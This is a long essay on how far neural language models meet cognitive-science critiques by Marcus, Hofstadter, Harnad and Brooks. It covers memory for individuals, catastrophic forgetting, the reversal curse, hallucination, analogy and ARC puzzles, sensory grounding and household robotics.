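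But evolution can pass on much less information through the genome than training can store in a model's weights. A model with 100 billion weights, at 16 bits each, stores 1.6 × 10^12 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds at most 6 × 10^9 bits, and it has to describe the whole body. If the brain has 10^15 connections, as Horgan assumed, the genome has at most one bit for every 170,000 of them. It therefore cannot record a separate strength for each connection and can only influence how the brain grows and learns.

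This makes it very unlikely that a newborn has anything like a trained language model. It doesn't rule out innate grammar, because a short set of instructions can produce a lot of structure. The length of evolution's search doesn't tell us what is innate either. Natural selection might have given children rules of grammar, a better memory or just a strong interest in voices, and any of these would help them learn from less speech. McCoy and Griffiths chose the languages their network practised on, but nobody has a similar record for the human brain, so finding out what newborns have requires experiments on newborns.

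## Whether networks keep facts about individuals apart

Four-month-old infants seem able to tell two identical rods apart. In a 1995 experiment, Spelke and colleagues showed them a rod going behind one screen and then, after a pause, an identical rod coming out from behind a second screen. Nothing crossed the gap between the screens. When the experimenters removed the screens, the infants looked longer if there was only one rod, so they apparently expected two.

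In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus used this experiment to support the last of his three requirements for a mind. The first two are variables and structured representations, and the third is a way of representing individuals as distinct from kinds. Adults plainly have one. For someone who lives alone with a three-legged dog, nearly every sighting of a dog is of one with three legs. They still believe that dogs normally have four, so they must be counting dogs rather than sightings.

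The networks Marcus was criticising represented a thing by switching on units for its features, so two cats with the same features produced the same input. He tested one of these networks on a task from the psychologist Cristina Sorrentino. She showed three-year-olds a toy bear in a bib, called it Zavy, moved it and took off the bib. Then she put an identical bear, wearing the bib, in the first bear's old place. The children still pointed to the first bear as Zavy, while Marcus's network favoured the second.

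### Aunt Esther wins the lottery

Marcus trained another network on facts about 16 people, and then on one new fact, that Aunt Esther had won the lottery. The network learned this, but it also predicted that 11 of the other 15 people had won.

A smaller network shows why. Suppose it has one output, for winning the lottery, with all its weights at 0, and the input for Esther turns on four feature units. Training the network on Esther's win raises those four weights equally until the output reaches 1, so each ends up at 0.25. Aunt Elaine shares three of Esther's features, so the output for her is 0.75, although the network had no training on her. For a neighbour who shares one feature, it is 0.25.

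Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart had presented this kind of spreading as an advantage. They wrote that if you learn that chimpanzees like onions, you will probably think it more likely that gorillas do. A network that Rumelhart built with Peter Todd learned that an emu is a bird and correctly inferred that it has feathers and wings. But when it learned that a penguin is a bird that cannot fly, the same arithmetic led it to infer that penguins are also fish, with gills and scales.

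Marcus proposed that the mind has a large stock of blank forms, which he called treelets, and fills in a new one for each fact. Adding a fact therefore doesn't change the facts already stored. But the forms do not generalise by themselves, so a separate mechanism has to infer that penguins have gizzards from the fact that birds do. Marcus admitted that he could say little about that mechanism.

His example also overstates the problem for large networks. If each person is represented by a random list of *n* numbers, two people's lists typically overlap by about 1/√*n*. With 10,000 numbers the overlap is about 0.01, so teaching the network that Esther won would change its output for a stranger only about 1% as much as its output for Esther. The problem remains for similar things, because a network that generalises well gives them similar lists.

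In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues ran something close to the lottery test on GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. They taught it one false statement at a time, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and then tested it on similar subjects. Before the change, the model gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one in 78% of these tests. The figure fell to 40% after ordinary training on the false statement, but only to 75% when they instead calculated a change to one layer that was meant to affect only the chosen subject. So Marcus was right that ordinary training on a single fact spreads to similar subjects, even in a transformer, but a carefully chosen change to shared weights can store a fact about one subject without affecting others much.

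### Learning new sums and losing the old ones

Overlap can also make a network lose what it has already learned. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the best-known demonstration, a 1989 experiment by the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen. They trained a network on 17 sums that involve adding one, such as 6 + 1, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on 17 sums that involve adding two. Its accuracy on the old sums fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

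People forget too, but usually less abruptly. In 1959 Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood had people learn pairs such as "dax" and "regal", and then the same nonsense syllables with different adjectives. People forgot the first pairs gradually as they learned the new ones.

French blamed the overlap between the network's internal patterns, because learning new answers changes the weights that produce the old ones. Researchers could reduce the overlap by letting fewer units respond to each item, but the network then generalised less well, as one would expect from the example of the chimpanzees and onions.

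Two later findings make the result less alarming. A network that seems to have lost everything can often relearn it quickly, so some trace must survive. Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington also found that if they began by training a network on a random sample from a subject with many regularities, later learning no longer wiped out what came before. Language models get this sort of preparation on an enormous scale. McClelland similarly links catastrophic interference to the rapid learning of facts that conflict with what a network already knows, as the facts about the penguin did.

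The other remedy is to mix old facts with new ones. McClelland and two colleagues got Rumelhart and Todd's network to learn about penguins by repeating all 56 of its other facts each time they presented the new one. Marcus objected that nobody learns about penguins by rehearsing everything else they know. That's a good objection to a theory of how people learn, but developers can train networks this way, and largely do. They train a language model on text about everything in shuffled order, so later subjects don't erase earlier ones. Forgetting becomes a problem again when they want to add something after training.

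### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often cannot do the equivalent. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, extra training on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, but always in the same order:

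| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the question gave only the description, the model considered the right name no more likely than a random one.

They also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Asked about the parents it had named, it identified the child in only 33% of cases, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. (A chart caption in the same paper gives 28%.) These figures are now out of date, and this part of the study was not well controlled, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had been trained on.

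Marcus said his 2001 book had given reasons to expect the result, and he blamed the lack of explicit variables and of operations over those variables. But models reverse a fact easily when it is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, put all the facts about a set of invented celebrities into the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it got nearly every reversal right. After ordinary training on the same facts, it got almost none. A model that can reverse a relation between any two names it reads has the operation, but can't apply it to a fact stored in its weights. Marcus mentions the success with prompts, but thinks it's a poor excuse.

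The main cause seems to be what the model is trained to predict. Predicting the end of "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" adjusts the weights to produce the film from the name, but not the name from the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a test where Meta's Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text running backwards as well as forwards, keeping names intact, which helped a great deal. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's score from near zero to 50% by changing only its training data.

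*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". Even after the reversal curse is fixed, a model that learns that every dog is a mammal should not infer that every mammal is a dog.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked what the successful remedies change inside a network. They hid words in the training text and had models fill them in. Accuracy on reversed questions was 0% if the hidden words never included the name the question would ask for, and 17% to 100% if they sometimes did, depending on the method and the facts. But the activations for a fact and for its reverse stayed far apart, and a simple classifier found no consistent step from one to the other. The models seem to have stored each fact twice, once for each direction, though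 the classifier could have missed a more complicated link.

In one respect, the reversal curse is the opposite of the Aunt Esther error. The network extended her win to people it had nothing to do with, whereas a model that has learned about Daphne Barrington's film fails to extend that fact even to a rewording of it. Marcus's diagnosis therefore fits the reversal curse less well than his remedy, treelets, which would deal with both problems because a single record can be found by looking up either part of the fact.

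### People with similar names

Wang and Sun's *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) is the modern work closest to his original mechanism. When each invented person had a single, unique code, ordinary transformers trained on many facts in both directions learned to reverse new facts well. Accuracy fell to 0.0% when the same people had two-part names, with ten people sharing each first name and ten sharing each surname.

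Wang and Sun suggest two causes. First, a transformer represents a person differently when reading the name and when predicting it, so it does not connect the two representations. Second, similar names activate some of the same units, so learning about one person shifts the network's representation of the other in proportion to the overlap, as in the lottery calculation.

Wang and Sun tested both ideas. A network that predicted the person's internal representation instead of the next piece of the name could reverse facts, but it got worse as more people shared names. In deeper networks, performance fell almost to zero when 20 people shared each name. Adding a memory layer, which in effect gave every name its own entry, helped far more than widening the network did, even with about the same number of weights. Size was therefore a poor substitute for separate records. But the memory layer did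 nothing for an ordinary transformer that still had the first problem. Wang and Sun also had to decide for the network which activations stood for people.

### Invented facts

Language models sometimes produce confident-sounding false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Marcus can fairly say that he published an example in 2001, in which a network wrongly identified 11 people as lottery winners. It is unclear whether today's errors have the same cause.

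In September 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech gave a different explanation. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned one cannot work it out. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of observations that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new.

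Further training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for errors. If a wrong answer loses three points, a model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6 if it answers, so it does better to abstain. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

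OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

The newer model gave no more correct answers than the older one, but it made about a third as many errors. Missing records can't explain that difference, though they may explain why both models gave so few correct answers. On this point the two accounts are partly compatible. Kalai and colleagues remark that a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it returned "I don't know" for everything else. A system with a separate record for each fact can detect that a record is missing, whereas a network that stores everything in shared weights always produces some output and has to learn separately when that output is unreliable.

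Marcus deserves credit for foreseeing that networks would produce false statements about individuals. The mechanism he illustrated with Aunt Esther probably explains some current errors, particularly confusions between people or things that resemble each other. It does not explain a made-up birthday, which requires only that a network lack the fact and tend to answer anyway.

### Memory outside the weights

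The simplest way round the problem is to include the relevant facts in the model's input, where a search engine can supply them. Models can keep such facts apart, for instance with the tags that Feng and Steinhardt found. OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-4o answered 38% of SimpleQA's questions correctly by itself and 90% with web search. Both figures are old by the standards of the field, but the gap is too large to be peculiar to one model. It somewhat overstates the benefit of search, since SimpleQA's questions are about facts that are already on the web.

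Search has much in common with treelets. Marcus imagined that a signal would go out to all the stored records at once, the matching records would respond, and a separate mechanism would draw the inferences. In a model with search, the documents are the records and the network draws the inferences. Marcus could reasonably claim to have described this arrangement, although his records were supposed to be inside the mind.

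McClelland has long argued that the brain does something similar. In his theory, the hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences while the cortex slowly learns what they have in common. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, including McClelland, 2025) applies this theory to AI. It starts with an experiment in which rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty, and ignored the food and water there. Once hungry, the same rats ran straight to the food, so they had learned where it was before they had any use for it. Networks mostly fail at this, and the reversal curse is one example. When the researchers gave a network a memory that returned the relevant past experience, it did better on many such problems. But no real search engine always returns the right experience, as their memory did.

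Putting facts in the prompt also works less well as the prompt grows. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues had to leave out seven-eighths of their largest sets of documents because models began to confuse things in longer prompts. Wang and Sun gave o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro arithmetic problems with up to about 6,500 facts in the prompt, and both models did markedly worse as the number of facts rose. A network with memory layers, trained to store the facts in its weights, declined only a little, though its designers had built it for the task.

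Whether models can keep learning after release depends on what counts as learning. Chatbots already save notes about their users and put them back into later prompts, and programming agents keep files of what they have found out. These notes last, but the model's weights stay the same. Changing the weights is harder. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write study notes on a passage and then trained it on them. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. As it studied one passage after another, however, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones, much as McCloskey and Cohen's network had got worse at the sums it learned first.

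As of October 2026, no developer seems to have shown publicly that a widely used model can keep adding new facts to its weights, one at a time, without this kind of loss. A note may be enough for a fact like Aunt Esther's win, but it is less clear that notes can replace what a new employee learns in six months on the job, much of which nobody would think to write down.

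## Analogy and unfamiliar puzzles put to language models

Copycat solved letter-string puzzles using about 60 concepts that Hofstadter and Mitchell chose for it. Nobody gave language models such a list, so their answers to the same kind of puzzle help show whether training can produce fluid concepts.

### GPT-3 and 57 students

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave a new set of letter-string puzzles to a late version of GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The basic puzzles used one of six changes, such as replacing the last letter with its successor (abcd to abce) or repairing a sequence (abcwe to abcde). Harder puzzles also complicated the string to be changed, for example by reversing it, doubling every letter or putting x's between the letters. The hardest combined three such complications.

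GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students'. If the students got half of a set right, GPT-3 would get about 64% right. Each added complication roughly halved GPT-3's odds and cut the students' by about a third. The kinds of puzzle that people found hard also tended to be hard for GPT-3.

Some puzzles went beyond letters. If abc becomes abd, what does "cold cool warm" become? GPT-3 did well on these puzzles, although solving this one means replacing "next letter" with something like "next step up in temperature". This kind of substitution is close to what Hofstadter meant by slippage.

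GPT-3 did less well when it had to use an analogy to solve a practical problem. One task was to move gumballs to a bowl out of reach, using things like a cane and a cardboard tube. GPT-3 could match this problem, part by part, with a story about a genie moving jewels, but most of the methods it proposed could not have worked. Because it had matched the two correctly, Webb and colleagues attributed the failure to its poor grasp of physical objects.

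The researchers also had to decide which answer to each letter-string puzzle counted as correct. A test that accepts only one answer cannot show whether a model would recognize any merit in wyz, the mirror-image answer that Copycat sometimes found for xyz.

### Shuffled alphabets

The alphabet appeared many times in GPT-3's training data, so the model might have relied on familiar sequences. Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested this in *Response* (2023) by making up a new alphabetical order and using steps of two letters instead of one. GPT-3's accuracy fell steeply, while people's stayed high. The model kept its accuracy only on problems that required removing a repeated letter, which doesn't depend on alphabetical order.

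Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test with 263 people and three OpenAI models. (This is the Mitchell who built Copycat with Hofstadter.) They moved between 2 and 20 letters to new places in the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and stated the new order in each puzzle. These are the shares of correct answers across all the alphabets, including the normal one:

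| Complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| One | 36% | 33% | 18% | 27% |
| Two | 32% | 19% | 13% | 22% |
| Three | 26% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

On the simplest puzzles, people did about as well with a strange alphabet as with the normal one, while the models did much worse. People got most of the harder puzzles wrong too, so the contrast is clear only on the easy ones. GPT-3's score of 33% is also inflated because it leaves out the symbol alphabets, on which people and the other models did very poorly.

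A second weakness appeared in digit matrices, where the solver fills the empty cell in a three-by-three grid of numbers. GPT-4 got 81% right when the empty cell was at the bottom right, compared with 72% for people. When the empty cell could be anywhere, GPT-4 fell to 48% and people scored 77%. GPT-4 could identify where the empty cell was, so it had apparently not misread the grid. A more likely cause is that filling the last cell only requires continuing the text, which is what GPT-4 was first trained to do.

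The order of the choices also affected GPT-4's answers, but people showed no such effect. Given a story and two possible matches, GPT-4 picked the right match 16 times out of 18 when it came first and 11 times out of 18 when it came second.

### Counting with code

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. In one of their puzzles, the 4th to 9th letters of the alphabet were k, w, b, f, z and t.

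One letter puzzle uses a reordered alphabet. In it, qahv becomes qahm, and the solver must change kwbf in the same way. In this alphabet v is 16th and m is 18th, so the last letter moves forward two places. Since f is 7th and t is 9th, kwbf becomes kwbt. Solving the puzzle this way requires counting along a list, which language models of the time did badly.

They therefore tried a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It usually used code to look up the letters' positions, without being told to. It got 40 of 60 puzzles right when the step was one letter and 30 of 60 when it was two, about as well as people did. Without code, GPT-4 did clearly worse than people. A fresh alphabet gave nearly the same results, so the model had probably not memorised the puzzles.

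In 23 of the language model's 50 errors, the answer followed a different rule that also fitted the example. If xklyw becomes xylkw, the intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the puzzle's alphabet, but "swap the second and fourth letters" works too. People make this kind of mistake about as often. Hofstadter would probably call such an answer literal-minded, like changing ijk to ijd because abc changed to abd.

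The reply is fairly good for shuffled alphabets, because the model still had to work out which rule to apply to the positions. But Lewis and Mitchell had checked that their models could generally name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, so trouble with counting should have mattered less when the step was one letter. Trouble with counting also doesn't explain the difficulty with the moved gap. And Hofstadter might not accept that counting is a separate skill, since much of what Copycat does is notice how letters are related.

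OpenAI has since replaced all of these models. Nobody seems to have published results on the shuffled alphabets for the leading models of 2025 or 2026. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, a 2025 survey, mentions that Claude 3 matched people on a related task that combines word meanings with strings of symbols, but that two other models did not.

The closest recent test, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), used two small open models and the ordinary alphabet. After two worked examples, both models could usually replace the last of three letters with its successor. Replacing the first letter with its predecessor was harder. One model, Gemma, got that letter right only 23.6% of the time, though it always copied the unchanged last letter. This difficulty may be related to the reversal curse, since people usually write the alphabet forwards.

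### ARC's coloured grids

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule changes with each puzzle, so remembering old ones is little help. Drawing on Spelke's idea of core knowledge, Chollet assumed only that solvers know about things like objects, small numbers and simple shapes.

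Here is a one-row puzzle in the same spirit, with digits for colours and 0 for the background:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 2 2 0 3 3 3 0 | 3 3 3 |
| Example 2 | 5 5 5 5 0 1 1 0 | 5 5 5 5 |
| Example 3 | 0 4 0 8 8 0 6 0 | 8 8 |
| Test | 9 9 0 7 7 7 0 0 | ? |

Someone who sees the grid as coloured bars will keep the longest bar and answer 7 7 7. The rule "keep the highest digit" also fits all three examples, but it gives 9 9. A person looking at colours wouldn't think of that rule, but a language model often receives the grid as digits. In 2025 Mitchell and several colleagues asked reasoning models to state their rules for simple ARC-style puzzles. Some models matched people's accuracy on text grids, but they stated the intended rule less often than people did and relied more on surface features.

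Making models larger produced little progress on ARC. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scored 76%, and 88% with 172 times as much computation. Computing power therefore helped, but much less than the change in training. OpenAI had also trained this version on three-quarters of ARC's public practice puzzles.

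The foundation has since released two harder tests. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but its puzzles often combine several rules. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them.

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (best model at its release, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

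### What targeted training could explain

The ARC-AGI-2 scores are hard to reconcile with the view that a network cannot find an unstated rule in a puzzle it has never seen. Nobody built the concept of an object or a number into these models. However, a developer can write a program that generates millions of practice puzzles, and that program would have objects, counting and symmetry built into it. Lake and Baroni's network learned to handle new invented languages in much the same way. A model trained like this would still be able to solve new puzzles, but only puzzles of a familiar kind. Developers say little about how much such practice their models get.

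ARC-AGI-3 was a good test of whether the models' skill would carry over to a new format. Models that could already solve most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles scored below 1% on it. The scoring exaggerates their failure somewhat, since it penalises a player for taking more actions than people need. Even so, a person who had become good at ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles would not do so badly at ARC-AGI-3's games. Much of the models' skill must therefore have been tied to the grid format. The rise to 62.7% within six months may reflect broader ability or practice on similar games, and we can't tell which from the scores.

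On the day Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own context management, software that controls what remains in the model's input as the record of a game gets longer. The lower figure is the fair one for comparing companies, because it comes from a standard set-up. The difference is more relevant to the argument about architecture, because the same network gained 37 points from a better arrangement of its memory, and memory is part of what the critics meant by a cognitive architecture. Engineers designed that part, though it is nothing like Copycat's list of concepts.

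High scores on ARC might also mislead people, as they once did in chess, which Hofstadter had expected only a generally intelligent program to master. A system that can master any kind of puzzle after enough practice is very useful, but slippage was supposed to work the first time somebody met a situation. A model's score on the day a new kind of test appears, before developers have had time to prepare for it, therefore bears most directly on Hofstadter's claim, and on ARC-AGI-3 that score was 0.50%.

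### Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter gave up many of his expectations about machines well before those scores. In 2018 he was still dismissive, writing of Google Translate that "It doesn't even know that words stand for things", a line David Brooks recalled in his column *Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed*. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* (2022), he called the achievements of neural networks astonishing but argued that GPT-3's fluent answers had no concepts behind them. For example, GPT-3 supplied a date when asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been moved across Egypt for the second time. GPT-4 soon handled some of his test questions, according to a forum post, *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*.

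In the June 2023 interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, Hofstadter said he had grown up with computers so rigid that one typing error could ruin a program. He had thought of AI as an attempt to make rigid systems behave fluidly, and had expected it to take hundreds of years. Then programs beat the best players at chess and Go, translated languages and wrote poetry. He said it was traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing".

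Hofstadter also suggested that the human mind may be less complex than he had believed when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a position close to the "deeply pessimistic view" he had once attributed to Kurzweil. The change was less sudden than it looked, because he had been saying such things in private since at least 2014.

Hofstadter was most surprised that signals pass through language models in only one direction. He said he would never have thought that "deep thinking" could come out of such a network. His own theory had led him to expect loops. In Copycat, active concepts influence what the program detects, and what it detects activates more concepts.

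But as commenters on the interview pointed out, a language model does have a loop. It writes a piece of a word, adds it to the text and runs the whole text through the network again. The loop is narrow, since only the chosen piece goes back in as new input, but a reasoning model may repeat it thousands of times before it answers. So these models' success is weaker evidence against Hofstadter's theory than he seemed to think, although a single pass does more than he expected.

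A few weeks later, Hofstadter sounded much more critical in The Atlantic. A reader had sent him an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice about why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) quotes him as saying that the essay had "zero authenticity" and calling such models repellent. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) reports his warning that treating systems with no experience outside text as reliable authorities would "undermine the very nature of truth". His criticism is consistent with the interview, in which he had said that the models still made many mistakes. The essay was also a poor test of thinking, because GPT-4 had to write about one man's private motives, which it could only guess at.

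Hofstadter still fears what AI may become. In 2008 he doubted that a singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries, but by June 2025 he considered it "very possible", he told Horgan (2025) in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*. In about 1993 he wrote an essay, "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether humanity's successors would still count as "us". He later changed the year to 2093, and in 2025 he wondered whether it should be 2033.

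Hofstadter remains unimpressed when chatbots talk about their own consciousness. In a letter to a reader, which Marcus published in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, he wrote that such passages sound like science fiction about conscious robots, which is plentiful in the models' training data. He attributed their appeal to people's tendency to read understanding into a program's words, called the Eliza effect after a 1960s chatbot. For Hofstadter, being an "I" means having experiences in the physical world, including suffering, joy and the fear of death, all of which a model could lack even if it solved every letter-string and grid puzzle.

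## What models know without senses, and what robots can do

Hofstadter's view that an "I" needs experience of the physical world is hard to test, but Barsalou's and Brooks's arguments are easier to check. If Barsalou and Brooks are right, a system trained only on text should know least about the senses and bodily movement, and should do badly outside narrow tasks.

### Rating the smell of a flower

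Psychologists have asked 3,500 people to rate how strongly they experience words through each of six senses, including sensation inside the body, and through movements of five body parts. "Flower" should score high for smell, for instance. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to four models from OpenAI and Google, using about 4,400 words. They also asked about seven features not tied to a sense or body part, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. When the models replied that they had no body, the researchers asked how much people experience each word in that way.

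They then compared how well each model agreed with individual people and how well those people agreed with one another. The last column counts the cases in which they found no sign that the model did worse:

| Kind of feature | Comparisons (four models × features) | Model did about as well as a person |
|---|---|---|
| No sense or body part named | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Bodily movement | 20 | 2 |

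Barsalou's theory predicts this decline, but GPT-4 accounts for all six successes in the last two rows. Its average ratings correlated with people's at 0.76 for touch and 0.64 for how exciting a word is, so its agreement with people did not always fall as the questions became more physical.

Unlike GPT-3.5, GPT-4 was trained partly on images. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most on features closely related to vision, such as how easy something is to picture. Google's models showed a weaker version of the same pattern. This suggests that images help, but the two OpenAI models also differed in other ways. GPT-4 improved on taste too, which photographs can't capture. GPT-3.5 fell short of the agreement between people by 2.79 standard deviations, and GPT-4 by only 0.05. Xu and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4, and DeepSeek trained that model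 on text alone.

GPT-4o-mini accepts images too, but its ratings of how visual a word is were unrelated to people's (a correlation of −0.08). Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained it further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. They measured whether words with similar sensory and bodily profiles for people also had similar profiles for the model, and the correlation on this measure rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on ratings of Dutch words raised the English score to 0.58, so the model had not simply memorised English answers. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet training on them also brought the model closer to people on bodily movement.

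Wu and colleagues' extra training gave the model numerical ratings but no new senses. The model may have already learned from text roughly how people experience these things, and the training then taught it to express this on a rating scale. Or the ratings may have supplied knowledge it lacked. The improvement across languages slightly favours the first explanation. Either way, a system can learn a good deal about people's sensory experience without having any of its own.

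Rating words is a narrow test, though, and a model may do well on it without thinking of the same things people do. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people had listed the properties of concepts, this time with 21 language models. The models' answers for abstract concepts differed consistently from people's, although Xu's models had done best on abstract features.

### How text carries distances and colours

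Text can carry information about space because people tend to mention nearby places together. Suppose newspapers mention Ashby with Barton 60 times, Barton with Colby 60 times, and Ashby with Colby 30 times. If the number of joint mentions is inversely proportional to distance, Ashby is twice as far from Colby as either is from Barton. Barton must therefore lie at the midpoint between the other two.

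Real newspapers are less tidy, but in 2009 Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed that they could estimate the positions of American cities from how their names occur in text. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark also estimated the latitude and longitude of places, using weighted sums of the activations inside Llama 2, a language model that Meta trained only on text. They needed the true coordinates of some places to find the right weights. As with the table of distances between towns, a few links to the world were enough to locate many other places.

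Text also contains information about how colours relate to each other. A sunset, a fox or a rusty gate may be red or orange but is seldom blue, so "red" and "orange" occur in similar sentences. *The Grounding Gap* cites a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues that recovered part of the structure of perceived colour from text alone. Qiu (2025) argues more broadly that predicting language is enough to produce concepts organised much like people's.

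This works only for things people write about. Few people describe how tightly they hold an egg or which muscles they use to get out of a low chair. Xu and colleagues suggest that this may be why the models did worst on bodily movement.

### Harnad and Brooks on language models

In 1990 Harnad doubted that any amount of text could teach a first language. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) admitted that ChatGPT's abilities with text had surprised him. He suggested that language at such a large scale contains helpful "biases" that make up for some of what the model lacks. He still denied that ChatGPT understands, because its words have no direct grounding and depend on connections that the people who wrote the training text had made through their own senses.

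In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more testable claim, using an imagined octopus that taps an underwater cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their messages. When a bear attacks one of them and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer. A current language model can give sensible advice about bears, but it has learned from a great deal of text about bears and sticks, while the octopus had only two people's conversation. The octopus may therefore fail because it has too little text, and not because it has never seen a bear.

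Brooks has also changed his mind about language. In 1990 he dismissed typed input and output as uninteresting, but in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* he wrote that language models had become fluent with "none of the long expected grounding in experience in the real world". He called changes like this "head spinning for most researchers, including me".

A system can learn to use an existing language competently without perceiving what it describes, so competent language use does not require direct grounding. Harnad's point about borrowed connections still holds, because nobody has shown that language could arise among systems that had never perceived anything.

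### Putting away the dishes

Moravec said in 1988 that it was easier to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. That is still true. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the best models match or exceed people on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics, while robots succeed at only 12% of "real household tasks".

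The 12% success rate for robots on household tasks comes from a simulation, not from real homes. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces it to a benchmark called BEHAVIOR-1K, on which the best team completed 12.4% of tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Experts Establish the "North Star" for Domestic Robotics Field* explains that the "V" in BEHAVIOR stands for "virtual". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contrasts the 12% with an 89.4% success rate on another benchmark, RLBench, but that is also a simulation. The contrast therefore reflects the difference between the tasks more than the difference between simulations and real homes.

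Many of the newest robots use a vision-language-action model, which works roughly like this:

1. Cameras photograph the scene, and a person gives an instruction such as "put the bread on the plate".
2. A network that has already learned from images and text on the web processes the photographs and the instruction together.
3. The network produces numbers that specify the next movements. For an arm with seven joints and a gripper, that means eight numbers for each small step.
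4. The robot moves, the cameras take new photographs, and the process repeats.

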